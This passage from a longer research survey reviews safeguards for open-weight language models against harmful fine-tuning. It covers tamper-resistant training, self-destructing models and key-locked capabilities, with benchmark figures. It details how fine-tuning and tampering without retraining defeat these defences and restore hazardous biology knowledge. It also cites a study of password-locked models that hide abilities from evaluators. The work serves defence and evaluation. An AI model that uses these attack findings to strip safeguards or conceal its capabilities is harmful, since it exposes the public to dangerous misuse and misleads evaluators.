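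There seem to be no public figures on whether locking has deterred piracy. Engels, Hoffmann and Paar write that researchers know little about what companies want from anti-piracy measures, because the companies keep this secret. Neither prevented thefts nor unnoticed copies would leave a record. The case for locks that only make attacks more expensive therefore depends on estimates of an attack's cost, such as the one by Rahman and colleagues, and on guesses about what a stolen design is worth.

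## Safeguards trained to resist fine-tuning

The value of a breakable chip lock depends on how much effort an attack takes. Researchers who build safeguards into open-weight models also make claims about the effort needed to attack them, which they usually measure in training steps. In each step, the attacker runs a small batch of examples through the model and adjusts its weights slightly. TAR, the best-known safeguard of this kind, increased the number of steps an attacker needs, but by much less than its inventors first claimed. It also made the model less capable.

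### What counts as tamper resistance

Tamper resistance is the effort a stated class of tampering needs to restore the blocked behaviour. A claim about it is incomplete unless it specifies the class of attack and the attack budget, which is the training steps, data and computing power the attacker may use. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares such claims to the certification of safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover longer attacks or other tools.

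*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TAR, limits what the attacker can do. It assumes an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune the model for, say, 500 steps. It excludes anyone who could spend a large fraction of the model's original training cost, because that person could train a model without safeguards.

Fine-tuning easily removes ordinary refusals, so a model that refuses harmful prompts is not necessarily tamper-resistant. Testers who only vary the prompt will miss this weakness. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* points out that the worst behaviour such tests find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

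A model that never learned the relevant knowledge presents a different problem, because the attacker has to teach it. Qi and colleagues suggest fine-tuning a model on unrelated material to tell whether knowledge is missing or only blocked. If the knowledge is really gone, it should not come back.

Step counts also leave out the skill needed to set up a run and the time lost on failed ones. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that AI help with the engineering could remove much of that barrier, leaving mainly the cost.

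### WMDP-Bio, a proxy for dangerous knowledge

Most tests of TAR use WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The full benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Each offers four answers, so guessing scores about 25%. The questions test expert knowledge close to dangerous information instead of asking for that information directly, on the assumption that a model without the expert knowledge would also lack the dangerous information.

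The score can mislead in either direction. A model that correctly answers questions about a related topic may be unable to guide someone through a dangerous project, and a low score may only mean that the model fails to answer in the expected form. Qi and colleagues found the second problem in the first publicly released TAR model. It scored about 25% in the standard question format but above 45% when they used another ordinary format and read its written answers, so it still had knowledge that the standard test missed.

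### Rehearsing the attack

Representation noising, an earlier defence from 2024, trains a model so that its representations of harmful questions look like random noise. Representations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes text, and they encode what the model has extracted from the text so far. Domenic Rosati and colleagues, who invented the method, reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break the defence.

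TAR, short for "tampering attack resistance", starts from a similar idea. Its first stage pushes the representations of restricted material towards random vectors. Its second stage simulates an attack during training. The main experiments used 750 rounds of this second stage, and each round goes roughly as follows.

1. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on restricted material, as an attacker would, for up to 64 steps.
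2. At several points along this run, the training program measures how far the attack has succeeded.
3. The program calculates what change to the weights would have made the attack less successful.
4. It applies that change to the original model, together with a second change that protects ordinary ability.

To do the third step exactly, the program would have to trace how each of eight billion weights influenced every step of the simulated attack, which would take far too much computation. TAR approximates this step by treating the attack as if it had added a fixed amount to each weight, so it applies whatever change would hinder the attacked copy directly to the original.

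The whole procedure looks for weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ).

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over such attacks. L_TR is low when the attack has failed, and L_retain is low when the model has kept its ordinary ability. The two λ values set the balance between these aims.

L_retain is the sum of the model's error in predicting ordinary text and the squared distance between its representations of that text and the ones it had at the start of the second stage. The distance term discourages the training from disturbing parts of the model that ordinary tasks rely on.

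For restricted knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues chose an L_TR that aims for high entropy, so that after the simulated attack the model spreads its predictions evenly over all possible next words. This kept the attacker's prediction error high for the whole simulated run. They chose this because, when they tried maximizing the attacker's error directly, it rose sharply in the first few steps but the attacker then recovered quickly.

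They also tested each stage by itself. The first stage alone lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 70.5% to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average. With only the second stage, the model scored 47.3% before the attacks and 35.5% after them. With both stages, it scored 28.1% before and 35.2% after. So the first stage hides the knowledge, but nearly all the resistance to fine-tuning comes from the second stage.

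### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues published the final version at the ICLR conference in 2025. They added TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta, and tested it against 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 in each of the other two subjects. Most attacks ran for 500 steps. The last two columns of the table give scores on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, excluding those close to the restricted subject.

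| Restricted subject | WMDP score without defence | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General ability without defence | General ability with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The biosecurity row is the most informative, because the undefended model's score could fall much further there. The best of the other defences in that comparison let the score return to 61.3%. But TAR also lowered general ability by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose users want the most capable model they can get.

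The test included some attacks because they had broken earlier versions of TAR. One kind had brought the biosecurity score back up to 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short version of it to the rehearsals, the same kind of attack reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They took this as a sign that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. The result also shows how much the resistance depends on which attacks the developer thinks to rehearse.

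TAR also gave some protection against attacks that it had not simulated during training. The model withstood attacks of 500 fine-tuning steps, although the simulated attacks had lasted at most 64, and simulating longer attacks made it resist for longer. Results were uneven against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small number of weights.

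TAR still allowed harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biosecurity-restricted model's economics score by 5 points and its WMDP-Bio score by only 2. However, when TAR defeats an attack, the model's general performance also drops, an effect that designers of self-destructing models seek. Someone who fine-tunes a TAR model on data that happens to include restricted material could therefore ruin it by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

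TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### Running the same attacks again

The first version of the TAR paper made the bolder claim that its safeguard resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues tested this by repeating three of the original attacks with the original code. They ran each attack five times, varying random factors such as the order of the training examples.

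According to the original paper, two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought the WMDP-Bio score back to about 45%. Those results were within the range that Qi and colleagues saw, but for all three attacks, the best of their five runs scored above 60%, not far below the undefended model's score.

An attacker can make several runs and keep the best one. If each run has a 30% chance of working, five independent runs will include at least one success about 83% of the time. Averaging over runs therefore understates the risk, as does averaging over 26 different attacks, because the attacker needs only one that works.

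Representation noising failed in the same way. In two of the three training configurations that Qi and colleagues repeated, the attacker's most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one.

Attacks also generally became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the original training program with a widely used standard one or slightly changed the configuration. They suspected that TAR worked largely by making the first steps of retraining unstable. Runs that stayed stable consistently recovered the score.

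They then applied their test for missing knowledge. Fine-tuning TAR on text outside the restricted subject largely restored its WMDP-Bio score. For representation noising, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful behaviour. Both defences had blocked the model's use of the knowledge without removing it.

### The reply from TAR's inventors

Tamirisa and colleagues looked into these findings and reported that the data they had used to preserve ordinary ability contained a good deal of restricted material, which explained why the first public model did so much better in another question format. They cleaned the data and trained new models. Qi and colleagues confirmed that the weakness was gone, but found that the new model was oversensitive to harmless biology questions and did worse on a range of other tasks.

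The other fault was in the software that shuffled the training examples. It used a default instead of the researchers' settings, so the test attacks presented examples in orders already used in TAR's rehearsals. With this corrected, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack five times. The defence held for about 500 steps in every run, and after that the outcome varied. The final paper claims resistance for hundreds of steps and reports scores averaged over three runs.

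The two groups disagree less than it may seem, since Qi and colleagues ran their attacks on TAR for 1,000 steps. Still, a safeguard that holds for 500 steps offers little protection if the attacker can continue to 1,000. The 500-step figure also depends on the attack, as Qi and colleagues had found a modified one that met much less resistance at the start and made steady progress from there.

### How long relearning takes

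*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), co-written by one of the inventors of representation noising, mainly examines what defences of this kind can ever guarantee, but it also reports a third test, which compares existing defences. The team fine-tuned each defended model in up to five configurations and counted the steps until its WMDP-Bio score passed 60% or the model broke down. Each count is an average of three runs. The table gives the results for the undefended model and the two defences described above, with the final score in brackets where a model never reached 60%.

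| Model | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Configuration 3 | Configuration 4 | Configuration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93 steps | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Representation noising | Over 510 (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | Over 510 (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |

TAR held in the first configuration, where its score barely changed, but lasted only 66 to 126 steps in the other four. A developer who had tested only the first configuration could accurately have reported resistance for more than 500 steps, but an attacker could have broken the safeguard in about a quarter of that by trying a second one.

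The comparison with the undefended model depends less on the configuration. In the four cases where fine-tuning overcame TAR, it took three to seven times as many steps as it did with no defence. These ratios are rough because the undefended counts are small, but they suggest that TAR adds some effort. Representation noising added hardly any effort in three of the four cases. An unlearning method called GradDiff lasted longer than TAR in three of the four, though its results varied widely between runs.

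The 60% threshold probably makes every defence look somewhat stronger than it is. The undefended model scored only 48% in this test before any fine-tuning, so a run that reached 60% had both undone the safeguard and taught the model something, or at least improved its performance on this kind of test. Tamirisa and colleagues had measured 70.5% for a closely related undefended model. Some of the gap between 48% and 70.5% may come from differences in how the two teams ran the benchmark, which is another reason not to read much into the exact percentages.

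### Two benchmarks and two rankings

TamperBench, the test of 21 models by Hossain and colleagues, measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, which was never TAR's strongest use. The benchmark is demanding because the researchers tried 40 configurations for each pair of model and attack, then kept the most harmful result that stayed within their limit on how much ability the model could lose.

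Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Hossain and colleagues found that most did no better than the original. TAR lowered the highest harm score the most, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. CRL lowered it by only 0.01, but reduced the harm caused by fine-tuning on benign data from 0.35 to 0.26.

TAR's lead came with a large loss of general ability. Before any tampering, it scored about 0.18 on a harder version of the MMLU test, against roughly 0.45 for the undefended model. Answers in the wrong format accounted for eight percentage points of that loss, and incorrect answers accounted for the rest. The low starting score also makes the harm scores hard to compare, since an attack on TAR counted as a success if the model kept nine-tenths of an ability that was already low.

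Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences to each of three models. Four of the defences left the average harm score after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended value on both models trained to follow instructions. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general ability and still left an average harm score of 0.70 or more. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

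Some defences worked better against a much weaker attack, limited to 64 steps and using mostly harmless data. When the team tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, the harm score on one model fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, no configuration of Booster or TAR kept the score below 0.82. Booster could therefore help against careless fine-tuning, a problem for companies that adapt open models, but fail to stop a determined attacker.

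Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, rank TAR last of eleven models. They argue that a test before and after an attack misses too much, since a model that holds for 400 steps is more resistant than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Their benchmark therefore measures each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. It multiplies safety, defined as the share of WMDP-Bio questions the model gets wrong, by capability, its average score on three general tests. The final figure, the tamper resistance integral, sums this product over the whole attack:

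TRI = ∫ Safety(t) × Capability(t) dt, from t = 0 to T.

On the reported scale, TAR scored 0.145 and an undefended Llama model scored 0.316. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special protection against tampering, scored highest at 0.358.

TAR came last because its capability score was only 0.144. Its safety score over the attack was 0.917, which means it got about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions right. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was probably failing to give valid answers.

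Whether that result is bad depends on what the safeguard is for. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that the defender has no reason to care how well a model works after someone has attacked it. By that standard, a safeguard succeeds if the model loses its abilities during harmful fine-tuning, yet the integral penalises that loss. An undefended model also scores better on the integral if it is generally capable, which helps explain why Phi-3-Mini ranks first. The loss of ability before any attack is a much stronger objection to TAR, because it affects every user. Qi and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues, and TAR's inventors all found such a loss.

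### Attacks that skip the retraining

TAR's inventors said they had considered only fine-tuning, but someone with the weights can also manipulate a model's internal activity, or control its prompts more closely than a customer of a closed model could. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, argues that tamper resistance requires more than resisting harmful fine-tuning, since these other methods can require far fewer resources. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that attacks without retraining also weakened TAR, though generally less than they weakened the other models tested.

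Developers have published very little about how well their models withstand adversarial fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing for this before publishing the weights.

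## Models built to fail when retrained for harm

When TAR defeats a fine-tuning attack, the model tends to lose general ability too. Some researchers have made that side effect the goal. A self-destructing model is prepared so that retraining it for harm may remove its refusals but also ruins its general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

Further harmful training should leave the attacker worse off with a self-destructing model, whereas with a model that merely learns harmful tasks slowly, an attacker who falls short can continue from the point reached and should make progress. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences into these two strategies, which it calls self-destruction and anchoring. TAR and representation noising are anchoring defences. An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, and each strategy tries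 to prevent one of the two. Tests of a self-destructing model therefore have to measure harmfulness and capability together, because a rise in harmful answers alone does not show that the attack succeeded.

### Removing the attacker's head start

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, coined the term, although Zloczower and colleagues class their method as anchoring. They wanted to raise the data, computing power and skill needed to adapt a public model for harm until an attacker would do as well to start from scratch. For an attacker with n training examples, they measured the head start that the released model gives:

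head start(n) = best score from the released model − best score from an untrained model.

Both scores are for the harmful task, and the attacker gets the same number of attempts with each model. If the difference is zero or less, the released weights save the attacker no data. The target is ambitious because few attackers could afford to train a large model from scratch.

Henderson and colleagues ran a small experiment with BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to remain good at identifying a person's profession but be hard to adapt to identifying their gender. They replaced the pronouns in the biographies with "they" and "their", because otherwise even an untrained model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples.

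MLAC rehearses attacks during training, an idea that TAR later adapted to large language models. The researchers gave a simulated attacker 50 attempts to find good training settings and repeated the search six times. At every data size, the MLAC model was about as poor a starting point for the attacker as an untrained model. Rehearsing attacks of 16 steps was enough to block attacks of up to 1,000 steps, while an older method without rehearsals made no visible difference.

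Henderson and colleagues studied only how much data an attacker would need to retrain the model, and left the question of computing power to later work. The designer also has to know the harmful task in advance and have examples of it. The researchers warned against overconfidence and expected attackers to overcome some of these defences.

### SEAM's opposed gradients

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) presents SEAM, a method designed to make a model collapse when it is retrained for harm. Training software calculates a gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the model's error on some examples, and then moves the weights the opposite way. SEAM trains the model until the gradient for harmful examples points in roughly the opposite direction to the gradient for ordinary ones, so a small step that makes the model better at harmful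 answers makes it worse at ordinary ones.

The training looks for weights θ that minimise

L_ul(θ) + α · L_up(θ) + β · cos(g_a(θ), g_b(θ)).

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. L_ul is low when the model is bad at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker needs more training steps, which do more damage to the model. L_up is low when the model refuses harmful prompts. α and β set the balance among the terms.

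Minimising the cosine exactly would require calculating how each part of the gradients depends on every weight, which is impractical for billions of weights. SEAM instead nudges the weights and measures how the gradients change. Wang and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error that shrinks with the size of the nudge, though in practice too small a nudge causes rounding problems.

The researchers prepared Llama-2-7B with 4,000 harmful and 4,000 ordinary examples. The standard attack used 1,000 other harmful examples and 250 training steps. It was run at five intensities, which differed in how far each step moved the weights. A classifier rated how harmful the model's answers were, and four general tests measured its ability. The scores after the attacks are averages of 20 runs.

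| Attack intensity | Harmfulness without defence | Harmfulness with SEAM | Ability without defence | Ability with SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 5.0% | 5.0% | 51.6% | 50.8% |
| 1 (weakest) | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 4 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 5 (strongest) | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

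Under the three weaker attacks, the SEAM model remained largely harmless and kept most of its ability. Under the two strongest, it collapsed, scoring close to chance, and sample answers were strings of disconnected words. The cosine term accounts for the collapse. When Wang and colleagues cut the term's weight to a hundredth of its usual value, an attack at intensity 4 raised harmfulness to 67.5% and left ability at 47.3%.

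They counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeded 10% while its ability stayed above 30%. No attack in the table met both conditions. They also tested four other models of three to eight billion parameters, and by their own figures, two of the 20 attacks on those models met both. A three-billion-parameter Llama model reached 17.5% harmfulness with 40.4% ability, and an eight-billion-parameter one reached 12.6% with 35.5%. Both were still far less harmful than the undefended versions, which scored about 78%. Before any attack, SEAM lowered the eight-billion-parameter model's ability from 61.5% to 55.2%, a larger drop than it caused in Llama-2-7B.

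### CTRAP's planted collapse

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) developed CTRAP to address a weakness in defences that try to remove only harmful knowledge. On Llama-2-7B, two such defences slowed harmful learning at first, but after about 400 training steps the model's error on harmful examples was close to that of an undefended model. They attributed this to the model's general ability to learn, which these defences leave intact, so they designed CTRAP to destroy that ability during an attack.

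The developer plants the collapse during safety training. Each round of training has four parts.

1. The software calculates how one step of harmful retraining would change the weights.
2. It works out what the model would be like after that step.
3. It measures how far this hypothetical model is from answering everything with a single repeated word, "error".
4. It adjusts the real model to bring the hypothetical one closer to that state, while training the real one to behave normally.

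The quantity to minimise is

L_align(θ) + λ · L_collapse(θ − α∇L_harm(θ)).

L_align is low when the real model behaves well, and L_collapse is low when the hypothetical one repeats the fixed word. The expression in brackets gives the weights after a harmful step of size α, and λ sets how much L_collapse counts. In one test, the harmfulness score rose from 2.2% at the chosen α to 12.2% when α was ten times smaller and 10.5% when it was ten times larger.

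Yi and colleagues assumed a fine-tuning service, where customers upload data and the provider runs the training. An attacker who has the weights can choose the training method as well as the data. The tests used either 100 to 500 harmful examples or a mix of ordinary and harmful data that was 5% to 25% harmful. The table gives the share of responses that a classifier judged harmful, averaged over these amounts.

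| Model | Harmful data, no defence | Harmful data, CTRAP | Mixed data, no defence | Mixed data, CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.4% | 5.2% | 16.2% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.2% | 10.4% | 22.7% | 3.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 22.4% | 1.5% | 15.4% | 1.3% |

The averages obscure an upward trend on Gemma, where CTRAP's score rose from 2.5% with 300 harmful examples to 7.2% with 400 and 11.3% with 500. That is still much better than the undefended model's 65.5%, but even the largest attack was small.

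Customers who fine-tuned CTRAP models on harmless data lost little accuracy. On three ordinary tasks, the fine-tuned models averaged 93.7%, 84.9% and 40.7% accuracy, compared with 93.0%, 85.6% and 40.7% for undefended models. Adding the safeguard made safety training 2.8 times slower, but the developer does this only once.

A third design, *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful prompts. Harmful retraining then cut one such Llama model's score on the general test MMLU from 47% to 29%.

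### What sets off the collapse

A designer can arrange a model's weights so that some changes damage general ability and others do not. This arrangement acts as the "trigger". The weights are numbers that the attacker's own software changes, and they contain no program that detects retraining. SEAM and CTRAP both use harmful examples to arrange the weights, so general ability should collapse when retraining changes the weights in much the same way as training on those examples would.

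A useful trigger has to respond to harmful material that the designer did not use to prepare the model. Wang and colleagues tested this by preparing a model with seven categories of harmful content and attacking it with seven others. The weakest attack raised harmfulness to 11.7% and barely reduced ability, so the model narrowly met their definition of compromised. The undefended model reached 27.1%. Stronger attacks left the prepared model's harmfulness at 1.5% or less, and its ability fell as the attacks intensified.

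The trigger should also not fire during harmless retraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, medicine or law, the model protected by SEAM scored within 1.4 percentage points of the ordinary one. Fine-tuning on questions that sounded sensitive but were harmless did not cause a collapse either.

These tests may have been easy, however, because SEAM and CTRAP both used BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers in which the harmful material is often blatant. In biology, a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack might train on much of the same text. The trigger depends only on how that text changes the weights, not on why someone trains on it.

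The form of training also matters. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. In *Token Buncher*, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a collapse defence against harmful reinforcement learning and reported that it cut harmfulness by 52.4%, compared with 10.1% for CTRAP.

When training data mixes harmless and harmful examples, the harmless ones partly offset the effect of the harmful ones. Yi and colleagues found that CTRAP models trained on such data were slower both to learn harmful behaviour and to collapse. Their evidence is a little unclear. They say the "collapse loss" rises as the trap takes effect, but by their formula it should fall as the model starts repeating the fixed word. They may have plotted the model's error on ordinary text instead.

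The SEAM model did not collapse in its mixed-data test. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness rose to 76.6% and the SEAM model's to only 9.5%, but the SEAM model's ability stayed at 50.8%. Wang and colleagues describe a graceful loss of ability, which their figures do not show. The SEAM model was protected in this case because it learned harmful behavior slowly, and self-destruction was meant to improve on that kind of protection.

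SEAM's original result did not carry over to a version prepared by another team. Kuo and colleagues retrained a SEAM version of Llama-3.1-8B on mostly harmless data, and harmful prompts then succeeded 73.4% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the undefended model. They had prepared SEAM with different data than its designers used, which may have weakened it. These figures also do not measure how much ability the model kept.

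Zloczower and colleagues tested the effect of longer training by the attacker. They applied CTRAP, SDD and four anchoring defences to four models, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three intensities. In all 72 runs the model became more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest intensity, all six defended models scored within 0.013 of the undefended one for harmfulness.

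In several runs harmfulness rose only as ability fell, so those figures do not mean that every collapse failed. Zloczower and colleagues did not test SEAM. In Wang and colleagues' own longer runs of up to 50,000 gentle steps, the SEAM model either stayed below 10% harmfulness or collapsed.

### Starting again from a saved copy

A collapse ruins only the copy the attacker was training. The attacker still has the downloaded file, or can download it again, and can start another run with different settings.

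Wang and colleagues studied a different problem, whether an attacker could repair a collapsed model. They retrained one on 10,000 examples, using about 50 times as much computing power as the original attack. Its ability score rose from 24.5% to at most 25.8%, about half the original 51.6%. They suggest that a full repair might take as much computing power as training a model from scratch. But an attacker who has kept the original file doesn't need to repair anything and loses only the computation used in the failed run, which was 250 steps in their standard test.

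A phone that erases itself after ten wrong passcodes is secure only if a thief cannot copy its contents first. A chip that erases its locking key after too many restarts relies on a similar limit on copying, but anyone can copy published weights.

The protection therefore depends on whether any run can produce a model that is both harmful and capable and, if so, how many runs an attacker needs to get one. A broad search like TamperBench's would test this better than a fixed list of attacks. The two successes against SEAM on the newer Llama models came from a list of only five intensities.

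### Tampering without retraining

An attacker who does no harmful retraining does not trigger the collapse. Kuo and colleagues tampered with a SEAM model without retraining it, and in each of three tests the share of harmful prompts that succeeded rose from at most 2% to more than 70%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports a similar weakness in a smaller self-destructing model. Attackers had defeated chip locks in the same way, by violating an assumption the defence relied on.

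Wang and colleagues had found this problem themselves. One attack of this kind succeeded 98% of the time against SEAM and 99% against the undefended model. Further training on more varied refusals reduced the attack's success rate to 36%.

Kuo and colleagues propose a defence called ART, which developers can add to other safeguards. Just as TAR simulates retraining, ART simulates tampering that doesn't involve retraining, and it adjusts the weights so that the tampered model is worse at producing harmful answers. The table shows how often harmful prompts succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B after each kind of attack.

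| Existing safeguard | Retraining, without ART | Retraining, with ART | No retraining, without ART | No retraining, with ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 76.8% | 99% | 65% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 73.6% | 98% | 78% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 43.0% | 83% | 67% |

ART helped against the kind of tampering simulated during its training, but it did nothing against retraining unless combined with TAR. SEAM with ART gave less protection against tampering without retraining than ART alone. TAR with ART was the best combination overall, but both kinds of attack still succeeded at least 43% of the time.

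On a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART reduced the success rate of tampering that involves no retraining from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% when added to SEAM, and from 76% to 55% when added to TAR. Used alone, ART also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 0% to 11%. Adding it to SEAM raised that share from 3% to 9%, while adding it to TAR lowered it from 13.5% to 5%.

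Kuo and colleagues present ART as a first attempt and expect that stronger versions are possible. But they doubt that any defence of this type will be enough, because it suppresses harmful answers while leaving the underlying knowledge in the model. They think robust safeguards for open weights will have to remove that knowledge.

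## Capabilities opened by a key

A key-locked capability is one that a released model is meant to show only when given a secret key. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model instead would also take it away from people with a legitimate use for it. Of all the safeguards for open weights, key-locking is the closest counterpart to logic locking, because the recipient holds everything except the key.

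Developers can put the lock in the model's learned behaviour, in the arrangement of its weights or in the hardware that runs it. The protection a design can give depends largely on whether the download contains the locked ability, whether the key must be on the user's machine, and whether one honest buyer could leak the ability to everyone.

### Passwords in the prompt

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a key of ten random tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. An authorised user puts the key in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. The researchers train the model on two responses to each question, a detailed answer and a refusal. They train it to prefer the refusal if the question is on the locked subject and the key is absent, and the answer in every other case.

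For each pair of responses, training minimises

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r(y) = β log [f(y) / f_ref(y)].

f(y) is the probability the model now gives response y, and f_ref(y) is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point.

Liu and colleagues tested three Llama models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, locking medical advice in one test and facts about invented authors in another. The models answered or refused correctly at least 99.7% of the time in the medical test and 94.8% to 98.1% in the invented-author test. The invented-author result is less impressive than it looks, because a model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 90.9%.

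The paper tested the lock with ten wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. It concludes that bypassing the lock without the key is "nearly impossible", but the test shows only that guessing fails. Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^45 ten-token keys. Chip designers before 2015 also relied on the large number of possible keys, which was little evidence of security against attackers who did not need to guess.

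Before SudoLM, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) had hidden models' abilities behind passwords to study whether evaluators could uncover them, in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Further training often recovered the hidden ability without the password. SudoLM's robustness test did not include further training.

*Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) does not use passwords, partly because customers can share them. It is designed for a company that sells a chatbot's features separately, such as mathematics or database queries. For each feature, the researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes the model refuse requests for that feature. When a customer logs in, the company attaches the adapters for the features that customer has not bought. During training, the researchers disturb the model's internal activity in ways that push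 it towards answering, and teach it to refuse anyway.

Locket refused every ordinary request for a locked feature, and performance on the unlocked features fell by at most seven percentage points. Adversarial prompts succeeded no more than 5% of the time, compared with up to 97% against a password lock. But these results hold only while the company runs the model. The adapters add refusals to a model that already has the locked features, so anyone with the files could run the model without the adapters. The Locket paper excludes that case, noting that earlier researchers with access to the weights had reactivated locked features by fine-tuning.

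### A key that rearranges the weights

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) designed a lock for open-weight models in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*. The key is a list of swaps that exchange about 5% of the parameters between layers, and the rearranged network has an extra ability. Without the key, the model works like an ordinary one.

Swapping weights in a finished model would wreck it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the beginning. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement's errors, while the other 95% learn from both. The public model therefore comes to rely on the weights that never move. The developer then teaches the keyed model its private material by changing only the swappable weights S, to minimise

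L_private(S) + β · KL(public model before ‖ public model now).

The first term is the keyed model's error on the private material. The second, weighted by β, measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted.

In a 650-million-parameter model, the keyed arrangement learned Spanish while the public one made no progress. In another test, the keyed arrangement learned to follow instructions and beat a comparison model more than 85% of the time, while the public one did so about 15% of the time. A smaller keyed model memorised 400 invented biographies perfectly, and its public counterpart recalled none. Preparing the keyed arrangement can add as little as 5% to pretraining computation.

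The researchers also tried to extract the biographies without the full key. Fine-tuning the public model on half of them revealed nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Applying part of the key recovered almost nothing until the attacker had more than 90% of it.

These results are better than those for password locks, but the fine-tuning test favours the defence. Each biography was invented separately, so learning one does not help a model with another. Skills generalise more, and examples of Spanish help a model with Spanish it has not seen. El Feghali and colleagues did not report this test for their language or instruction-following models. They cite the enormous number of possible rearrangements as a further obstacle, but that number again measures only how hard it is to guess the right one. They offer no security proof, and they acknowledge that private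 training leaves traces in the weights and that they did not test stronger attacks.

The key for the 650-million-parameter model takes up about 13 kilobytes. The designers present this as an advantage, since a small key is easy to distribute. Thirteen kilobytes is also too small to hold a working knowledge of Spanish, so nearly all of that knowledge must be in the public download.

A developer could instead withhold the part of a model that holds the sensitive knowledge. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a separate module to the network for each sensitive subject and steer what the model learns about that subject into that module. They suggest deleting such modules before an open release. In their 800-million-parameter model, each module has 49 million parameters, or roughly 100 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. A developer could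 give the missing module to approved users, and it would act as a very large key.

### Locks in the accelerator

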